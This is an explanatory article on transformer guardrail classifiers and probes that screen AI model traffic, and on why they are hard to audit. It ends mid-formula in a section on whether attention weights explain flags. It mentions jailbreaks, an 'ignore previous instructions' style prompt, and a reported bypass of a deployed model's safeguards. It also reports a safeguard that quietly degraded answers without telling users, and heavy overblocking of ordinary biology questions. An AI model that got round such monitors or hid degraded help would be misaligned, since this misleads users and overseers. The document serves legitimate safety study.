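# Transformer classifiers as guardrails on AI models: why they are hard to audit and how their decisions are explained

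## What is a guardrail classifier, and how does it turn text into a decision?

A guardrail classifier is a model that scores the inputs or outputs of another model while that model is in use, so that the surrounding system can allow, block or reroute the text. The protected model is called the target model, and is usually a large language model behind a chat product. AI companies train target models to refuse harmful requests, but this training leaves gaps. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safeguards) about chemical weapons. The model refused 14% of them on its own and more than 95% when classifiers were added to the system.

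According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, rule-based guardrails match fixed patterns such as phone numbers, while learned classifiers generalise better to new attacks. Most of these classifiers are transformers, neural networks built on the attention mechanism explained below. Social media companies had classifiers for harmful text long before chatbots, but *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) explains that these tools work poorly as guardrails because each enforces one fixed policy and none distinguishes a user's request from an AI model's answer.

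### Prompt, answer or exchange

A classifier on the prompt can stop a request before the target model writes anything. A classifier on the answer can catch harmful text even when the request looked harmless, but chat products show the answer as the target model writes it, so a check on the finished answer would come after the user had seen the text. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their output classifier to give a new score after every token (a word or a piece of one). Each score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off the first time a score passes the threshold.

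Some answers look harmless without the question, so a classifier can also score the whole exchange. Meta's instructions for Llama Guard 4, in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, tell developers to leave the answer out of the classifier's input when judging the user's message and to include both when judging the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores the prompt alone and then rescores the exchange as the answer grows. It used about 50% more compute because the output classifier it replaced was smaller.

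### Three designs

Prompt Guard 2, from Meta, is an encoder with a classification head. An encoder is a transformer that turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, using all the other tokens as context, and generates no text. The head is a small final layer that converts the result into a probability for each label, here "benign" and "malicious". Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* reports a score of 0.001 for "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a text that tells a model to ignore its previous instructions. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* lists the larger version as having 86 million parameters, accepting 512 tokens at a time and taking 92.4 milliseconds for a full window on an A100 graphics processor. Meta trained it on ordinary web text and user prompts, known attacks, synthetic attacks and the results of attacks on earlier versions. The label "malicious" covers explicit attempts to override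 a model's instructions, whether or not the prompt asks for anything harmful, so the classifier can correctly label a plainly worded dangerous request "benign".

Llama Guard, also from Meta, is a language model that writes a verdict. Its input is a kind of form: a list of harm categories, the conversation, and an instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any violated categories on the second. Inan and colleagues built the first version from Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with only 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, a quarter of which they held back for testing. They also altered some training examples on purpose: they deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe". The same text can therefore be unsafe under one written policy and safe under another, which is the main attraction of this design. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters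 and a default list of fourteen categories. (Some guardrails of this type also write out reasons, which a later section examines.)

The third design dispenses with a second language model. A probe is a small classifier trained on the target model's activations, the vectors that the target model computes in its layers anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The economy is large. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, against some 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The price is dependence on one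 target model, since a probe fitted to its activations has no meaning on another's. (What a probe's weights reveal about its decisions is a separate question, for a later section.)

### One decision, step by step

Take the text "ignore your rules" and suppose that each word is one token. The model looks up a learned vector for each token and adds information about its position. An attention head then multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, combined them in the formula that transformers still use:

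$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Softmax exponentiates every number in a row and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives the attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1 in each row. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such a row as a probability vector over the tokens from which one position takes its content.

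This example follows the position of "rules" through one head with $d_k = 4$, using invented numbers throughout. Its query is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys of the three tokens are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 0, 0).

| Token | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignore | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (2, 0) |
| your | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |
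| rules | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |

The head's output at this position is the weighted sum of the values:

$$0.665\,(2,0)+0.090\,(1,1)+0.245\,(0,2)\approx(1.42,\;0.58)$$

Without the division by √4, the weights would have been 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117. Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products tend to grow with $d_k$, and softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one token, which leaves very small gradients to learn from.

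A transformer layer runs many heads in parallel (eight in the original transformer, with $d_k = 64$) and adds their combined output to the vector at each position. It then passes each position separately through a small feed-forward network and adds that result to the vector. The next layer does the same with the updated vectors. In an encoder, every position can use information from every other position, but in a language model such as Llama Guard, a mask sets the attention weight on later tokens to zero, so only the last position can use information from the whole text.

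At the end there is one final vector $h$, which encoders usually take from the first position and verdict-writing models from the last. The classifier multiplies it by a learned weight vector $w$, adds a constant $b$, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With $h = (1.5, -0.5)$, $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = -1$:

$$z=w\cdot h+b=3-0.5-1=1.5,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\approx 0.82$$

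The number $z$ is the logit, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and 0.82 is the score. The system blocks "ignore your rules" if the threshold is 0.5 but allows it if the threshold is 0.9.

Llama Guard arrives at nearly the same formula by a detour. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit and turns the logits into probabilities with softmax. If practically all the probability falls on "safe" and "unsafe", as one would expect after this training, the probability of "unsafe" is

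$$\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}=\sigma\left(z_{\text{unsafe}}-z_{\text{safe}}\right)$$

which is a sigmoid of a difference, with the difference between two rows of the output matrix in the role of $w$. Logits of 2.0 and 0.5 give 0.82 again. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes this use of the first token's probability as a score to compare with a threshold. Not everyone keeps the score. The software wrapper that Mozilla.ai documents under the title *Llama Guard* returns the written verdict alone, and whoever uses it has no threshold to move.

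A probe needs one more step, because it scores every token and those scores have to be combined into one. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten consecutive tokens have a logit of 5 and the other 990 have a logit of −1. The mean logit is −0.94, which gives a score of 0.28, so a probe that averages over all the tokens lets the prompt pass. A probe that averages within a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result gets a logit of 5, which gives a score of 0.99. Kramár and colleagues found that their averaging linear probe missed 99.1% of attacks placed inside very long prompts, while the probe they selected, which uses sliding windows and attention-like weights, missed 3.0%. Taking maxima can also cause false positives. One of their variants, which kept only the highest token for each of twenty heads, flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

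### Thresholds and errors

Training sets $w$ and $b$, but people choose the threshold, and that choice trades missed attacks against false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 10 times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about computer security. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that the system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

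The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses. In terms of counts, with TP and FP for correct and false alarms, and TN and FN for correct and false all-clears:

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad \mathrm{FNR}=\frac{FN}{FN+TP}$$

Recall is 1 − FNR, the share of harmful texts caught. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, $TP/(TP+FP)$. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

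$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

F1 is popular because it is a single number, but it can mislead because it depends on the share of harmful texts in the test set. Take a classifier with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%. On 10,000 texts, half of them harmful, it makes 50 false alarms and misses 500 harmful texts, for an F1 of 0.94. If only 100 of the 10,000 texts are harmful, it makes 99 false alarms and misses 10 harmful texts, and F1 falls to 0.62 even though the classifier and threshold are the same. Harmful requests make up an even smaller share of real traffic.

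The two error rates depend on the kind of text but not on the proportion of harmful texts. An auditor can therefore learn very little from a false positive rate without the name of the test set. The Mozilla.ai page reports a false positive rate for Llama Guard 3 of 2.8% on XSTest and 12.6% on OR-Bench, two collections of acceptable prompts that resemble harmful ones. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions.

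AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against false positive rate, measures a classifier's performance without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Since AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no company would use, two classifiers with similar AUCs can perform very differently in practice. Meta reports AUCs on English text of 0.987 for the first generation of Prompt Guard and 0.998 for the second. With the false positive rate held to at most 1%, the first caught 21.2% of attacks and the second 97.5%.

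Companies with live products usually also report the refusal rate, the share of all traffic that the system blocks, which they can measure without labeling the traffic. Because nearly all requests are harmless, the refusal rate gives a rough estimate of the false positive rate, but a classifier that misses most attacks can also have a low refusal rate.

### Cascades

Sharma and colleagues built the training data for their 2025 system from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model without refusal training generated requests and answers for each kind, and automatic rewriting added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak styles. Contractors supplied more harmless texts to reduce false alarms. The researchers then fine-tuned (trained further) smaller language models on this data as separate input and output classifiers.

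An early prototype withstood an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attacks by paid testers, none of whom found a jailbreak that worked across all the test questions. But it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The human testers attacked only the prototype, and the evidence that the improved version is robust comes from automated tests.

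A cascade saves compute by using a classifier that needs little of it to score every text and passing only doubtful cases to one that needs more. If the two use $c_1$ and $c_2$ units of compute per text and the first escalates a share $p$ of the traffic, the average compute per text is $c_1 + p\,c_2$. Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade whose first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on every exchange, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but does not itself cause a refusal, so the first stage's threshold can be low. It also has to be low, because a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

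Since the first stage dominated the bill, the researchers replaced it with a probe on the target model. The probe scores every exchange as the answer appears and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The final logit combines both:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A mildly suspicious probe logit of 1 and a reassuring classifier logit of −2 give −0.35, a score of 0.41. Averaging helps because the two make different mistakes: on jailbreak attempts the probe's scores correlated less with those of the external classifier than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which records decisions without acting on them. Out of 100,000 exchanges, roughly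 5,500 went to the second stage and 50 would have ended in a refusal. They compare four systems:

| System | Compute (first row = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious failures that testers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
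| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The saving in compute is clear, although some of it comes from newer models and better engineering. In the two-stage cascade, the updated second-stage classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction out of the total 5.4-fold reduction. The other columns are less conclusive. The paper's headline comparison is between its 0.05% refusal rate and the 2025 system's 0.38%, but its own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The robustness result in the last row is based on a single failure, and the one in the second row on two.

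In the Google cascade of Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, the probe can block a prompt by itself. The system compares the probe's score $s$ with two thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$. It allows the prompt if $s \le \tau_1$, blocks it if $s \ge \tau_2$, and otherwise sends it to a prompted language model. Paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and it sent only around 8% of prompts to Flash. The error bars overlap, so the lower cost is much better established than the lower error.

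### Faithful and plausible explanations

Anyone with the weights can repeat the exact arithmetic behind every score in these systems. But when a model has millions or billions of parameters, that arithmetic doesn't help a person whose request the system has blocked, or the engineer who has to decide whether the block was a mistake. They need a shorter explanation, which can seem plausible and still be wrong.

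Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose a classifier blocks a pupil's question about bleach, and a reviewer reads that the question "mentions a hazardous chemical". That explanation is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the score rose because the pupil left out the question mark, which harmful questions in the training data more often lacked. An engineer who believes the explanation will rewrite the chemicals policy and leave the fault in place. Most readers would mistake the faithful explanation, "no question mark", for a bug in the explanation tool. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it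 has legal consequences.

Researchers do not always use "faithful" to mean the same thing. In research on chatbots that invent facts, it often means that an answer agrees with the user's input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this from faithfulness to a model's internal process. Measurement is a harder problem than terminology. Plausibility is easy to test by asking people, but *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) found that faithfulness had no agreed metric and that most evaluations of the explanations language models write about themselves had measured plausibility instead.

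## Why is a guardrail classifier hard to audit?

An auditor of a guardrail classifier wants to know which rule it enforces, how often it errs and on whose texts, why it flagged a particular text, and whether the answers will still hold next month. If the guardrail were a list of banned phrases, the auditor could answer most of these questions by reading the list. But a trained classifier's rule is spread across its parameters. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model is small by current standards, yet it has 86 million of them, none of which means much alone. A company's written policy describes the rule its engineers intended, which may not be the rule the classifier enforces. To find the latter, an auditor has to see how the classifier labels many texts, which requires correct labels to compare against, enough harmful examples and access to the system.

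### Reviewers disagree about the right answer

"Harmful" has no formal definition, so auditors compare a classifier's decisions with people's, and people can disagree. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Two reviewers could both read a question about purifying venom correctly and still label it differently.

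Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reviewers label the same 1,000 texts. Both call 40 texts harmful and 900 harmless, and they split on the other 60, with each calling 30 of them harmful. They agree on 94% of the texts, which sounds reassuring, but most of that agreement comes from the easy harmless ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.94-0.87}{1-0.87}\approx 0.54$$

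Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each reviewer called 7% of texts harmful at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a classifier copied the first reviewer exactly and was graded against the second, it would miss 30 of the 70 texts the second reviewer called harmful. An auditor might report this 43% false negative rate as the classifier's error rate, but it would reflect only the disagreement between the two reviewers.

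Reviewers disagree less when the policy is detailed, but every error rate then depends on that policy. With a classifier like Llama Guard, each customer can change the policy.

### Five misses in a million requests

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, which makes missed ones very hard to find. If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest leaves 5 harmful requests among about 999,000 unflagged ones.

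| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,095 | about 998,905 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 95/1,095, or about 9%, so more than nine in ten flags are false alarms even though both error rates look excellent. The auditor can at least measure precision with little work. One person could read all 1,095 flagged texts in a few days, and a random sample of 200 would give the precision to within about four percentage points. The same reading also gives a good estimate of the false positive rate.

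The misses are harder to find. Of the roughly 999,000 texts the classifier allowed, five are harmful, or about one in 200,000. A random sample of 1,000 allowed texts has a 0.5% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 10,000 has a 5% chance. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 450,000 texts. At a minute each, that would take more than four years of full-time work.

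An auditor could read a random sample of 10,000 allowed texts, find no misses, and still be unable to distinguish a classifier that catches 95% of harmful texts from one that catches 24%. When a random sample of $n$ allowed texts contains no misses, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate among all allowed texts is roughly $3/n$, or 0.03% for 10,000 texts. At that rate, about 300 of the 999,000 allowed texts would be harmful, and the classifier would have caught only 95 of 395 harmful texts.

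Reviewers' own mistakes make this worse. If a reviewer wrongly labels one in 1,000 harmless texts as harmful, then in 200,000 allowed texts they will flag about 200 harmless ones and, on average, one real miss. A later section describes sampling designs that reduce this problem. Test sets with many harmful texts avoid it, but their results apply to real traffic only if the texts resemble what users send.

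Error rates for particular groups of users are even harder to measure. If 1% of the million requests are in one minority language, that group sends 10,000 requests. At the average rates, these would include one harmful text and produce ten false alarms. Chance alone moves a count of ten by about three either way, which could easily hide a false positive rate a third higher than everyone else's. One harmful text is far too few to estimate the group's false negative rate. Companies may also treat accounts differently on purpose. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic says that its work on the safeguards for two later models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, includes "factoring in a range of account trust signals". A test from a new account may therefore not show what an established customer gets.

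Since people can't read enough traffic to find the harmful conversations a classifier misses, a company can use a stronger model as the judge. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses each conversation right after answering. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another model, so they leave out harm that both models overlook, and a false alarm by the stronger classifier counts as a miss if Claude didn't flag the same conversation. Since June 2026, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

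### Claude Fable 5, June to August 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which went only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's announcement, classifiers on Fable 5 covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (the use of a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier fired in Anthropic's apps, the system sent the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a cascade that starts with a probe, like the one Cunningham and colleagues built. Anthropic put coverage and robustness first to launch sooner, and left precision for later.

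Many of the false alarms were deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, explains that the company sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are probably harmless. This "safety margin" means that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier reaches only harmless material. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (2026), an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that its journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8. By the time the article was published, the same question got a normal answer. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test with no named author or date, used 120 exam questions from the public benchmark MMLU, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safeguards blocked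 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The safeguards blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of the 15 on virology. They blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and none of the 15 on computer security.

The test is small. Its main finding is that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal. The evidence that it blocked a lot of ordinary coursework is much stronger, because 15 blocks out of 15 would be unlikely if the true rate were much below 80%.

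Whether those blocks were errors depends on the rule, and Anthropic described the rule in several ways on launch day. The announcement said that Fable 5 would fall back for "most requests related to biology and chemistry". *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a developer guide (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), said "every topic related to biology and cybersecurity", but also listed lab methods and molecular mechanisms as triggers for the biology category. The system card described restricting "frontier research capabilities in biology". Blocking the giraffe question was correct under the broadest of these descriptions and a mistake under the narrowest.

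### Conflicting trigger rates

Reports about Fable 5 give trigger rates from 0.03% to nearly 100%. These figures seem to conflict mostly because they have different denominators. According to Anthropic's announcement, the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation together fired in less than 5% of sessions on average in ordinary use. The 0.03%, which Fortune (2026) reported as Anthropic's estimate, is a share of traffic and covers only a fourth safeguard, against requests for help with developing frontier language models.

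The high figures come from benchmarks, which contain far more science and security questions than ordinary use does. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collects several. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. The reported figure was about 35% for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks. Another testing company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. That result seems hard to reconcile with the 15 computer security questions that passed without a block in the MMLU test, unless the classifier reacts to practical tasks and lets textbook knowledge through.

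A classifier's flag rate also depends on whether it is measured per request or per session. If a session has 20 requests and each has an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 5% of sessions will include a flag, which is about 20 times the rate per request.

### The rewritten classifiers

On 12 June, Anthropic suspended both models after the US government applied export controls to them. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic thought the bypass reached only the safety margin, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

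By contrast, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. Over several weeks it rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify in detail which harmless uses to allow. It also consulted experts, generated new data and retrained the classifier. On 7 August Anthropic reported that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its own testing. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

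If the new classifier still catches everything the new rules forbid, about 85% of the earlier fallbacks in that testing were on requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. But the company gave no miss rate from before or after the change. It said only that it had verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 fallbacks, 60 of them on harmful requests, and the new one produces 150. The reduction is 85% whether those 150 include all 60 harmful requests or only 20.

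A fall in false positives can also come from a change in what the classifier is meant to block. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's page on the next version of the model, reports that the newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may now have the model look for vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. An auditor can't tell from the percentage alone how much of the fall came from more accurate classification and how much from the looser rule.

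### What outsiders can check

A developer whose request is blocked learns little about why. The response that Bricken and colleagues document gives a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a stock explanation, but no score or threshold. Outsiders therefore can't tell a borderline decision from a clear one, and even the category can be missing. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers also read files, search results and the model's stored memory, so the cause may not be in the user's message. Blocks are also easy to miscount, because after one fallback to a weaker model, the system can send later turns of the conversation straight to that model, and a single flag may account for many rerouted answers.

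Companies have a reason to withhold details that would help auditors, because attackers could use them too. If a classifier's score were published, an attacker could change a prompt word by word and keep whatever lowered it. Anthropic at first went further and made its safeguard on frontier model development invisible to users. The original system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said that Fable 5 would give less effective help with such work without telling the user. An outside auditor could hardly have distinguished a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one. After protests, Anthropic made the safeguard visible within 48 hours. In a statement from its developer account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, the company explained that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and called the invisible version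 the wrong tradeoff.

Some outsiders got closer access. In brief testing before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the cybersecurity safeguards from before and after the July update, and Anthropic reports that the center's researchers agree they are "extraordinarily strong". These tests measure how hard a system is to break, but not its error rates on ordinary traffic. To measure those, an auditor needs a sample of that traffic, including requests the classifier allowed.

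Outsiders could reproduce some of the published figures much more easily than others. One of the easier figures to check comes from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to build working attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The safeguards therefore missed only 0.7% of attempts, but they let many turns through before flagging the others.

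| Published figure | What an outsider would need to repeat it |
|---|---|
| Fallbacks in less than 5% of sessions | Anthropic's traffic records |
| About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Anthropic's test requests and both versions of the classifier |
| Over 99% of attempts with the reported bypass blocked | The prompts from Amazon's report |
| 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts flagged | The benchmark and paid access to Fable 5 |
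| 43 of 120 exam questions blocked | The public questions and access to Fable 5 |

Anyone who repeats the last two measurements will test whichever classifier is running that day. Between June and August, Anthropic changed the safeguards on frontier model development, cybersecurity and biology without changing the model's name, "Fable 5". The August biology update reached Anthropic's own apps and developer platform before the large cloud providers, so two customers could send the model the same question in the same week and have it checked by different classifiers.

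Auditors also can't rely on old traffic for long, because Anthropic keeps requests to Fable 5 for 30 days and then deletes them in almost all cases. This protects customers' privacy, but it means that an auditor who arrived in September could not have run June's requests through the new classifier. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept a copy of its private questions under the same retention rule.

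## Do attention weights show why a text was flagged?

An auditor who wants to know why a classifier flagged a prompt would naturally look at its attention weights. In the simplest design, each token has one weight, which the classifier computes anyway. Shading each word by its weight gives a heat map. In the first section's example, the weights on "ignore", "your" and "rules" were 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245, so "ignore" would be darkest, as most people would expect.

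Researchers have used attention this way to look for bias. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which De-Arteaga and colleagues examined classifiers that guess a person's occupation from a biography. They inspected the attention on words such as "she" and wrote that the weights "indicate which tokens are most predictive". From 2019 to about 2022, researchers argued about whether this is generally true. If it were, heat maps would be faithful explanations and much of an auditor's work would be easy.

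The central experiments used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. A recurrent network goes through a text one word at a time and carries a running summary along. The versions in this dispute did so in both directions, so the vector for each word already contained information about the words around it. A single attention layer then gave each vector one weight, and a final layer turned the weighted sum into a prediction. As Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, transformers differ from these classifiers in having more than one attention mechanism. (The complications that many layers add have a section of their own.)

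### Two heat maps, one score

With a single attention layer, the logit is easy to take apart. Let $h_t$ be the vector for token $t$, $\alpha_t$ its attention weight and $w$ the weight vector of the final layer. Leaving out the constant $b$,

$$z=w\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t=\sum_t \alpha_t c_t,\qquad c_t=w\cdot h_t$$

Here $c_t$ is what token $t$ would contribute if it had all the attention. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, with contributions of 2, 2 and −1:

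| Token | Contribution | First weights | Product | Second weights | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Logit | | | 1.7 | | 1.7 |

Both sets of weights give a logit of 1.7 and a score of 0.85, so the system makes the same decision at any threshold. But one heat map shows token 1 as the most important word, and the other shows token 2. Any other split of 0.9 between the first two tokens, including (0.9, 0, 0.1), also gives 1.7. In general, $n$ weights must satisfy only two equations, one for their sum and one for the logit, so $n-2$ of them can vary as long as none goes below zero. The model's output therefore does not uniquely identify the weights, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, still gives as the mathematical objection to attention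 maps.

Attention weights are also never negative, so they don't show whether a token counted for or against blocking. With weights of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the same prompt gets a logit of 0.2 and a score of 0.55. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would block it, and token 3 would be the darkest on the heat map, even though it was the only token that counted against blocking.

### Shuffled weights and searched-for weights

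The example proves only that such cases are possible. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined how common they are in models trained on ten English datasets. Seven of the datasets were for binary classification, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones or identifying whether a patient had diabetes from a hospital discharge summary. The other three were for answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

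They first checked whether attention agrees with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the word's input changes slightly, and the change in the output when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

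On IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means the two agreed on the order of about 69% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Averages across all the datasets ranged from 0.08, on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, to 0.47. When Jain and Wallace repeated the comparison with a much simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours, τ on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspect that the recurrent network spreads information between words before the attention layer weights them. If so, the weight that a heat map shows for a word belongs to a vector that also carries information from elsewhere in the text.

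A long text has many irrelevant words, and their ranking is mostly noise, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but note that the same noise should also have affected the simple model and lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was generally much higher. Neely and colleagues, whose work Chaszczewicz (2023) discusses in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, raised an objection that is harder to answer. Disagreement with gradients counts against attention only if gradients are close to the truth, and they found little correlation among a range of attribution methods.

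The other experiments avoid that problem because they compare the model only with itself. Jain and Wallace left the trained model as it was, shuffled the attention weights among the words of a text 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was close to zero, even when one word had started with a very high weight. In one negative film review, the heat map highlighted "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". The model's output was 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, and shuffling the weights typically changed it by 0.006.

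They then searched each text for weights as different as possible from the real ones that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\beta)=\frac12\sum_t\alpha_t\ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t}+\frac12\sum_t\beta_t\ln\frac{\beta_t}{m_t},\qquad m_t=\frac{\alpha_t+\beta_t}{2}$$

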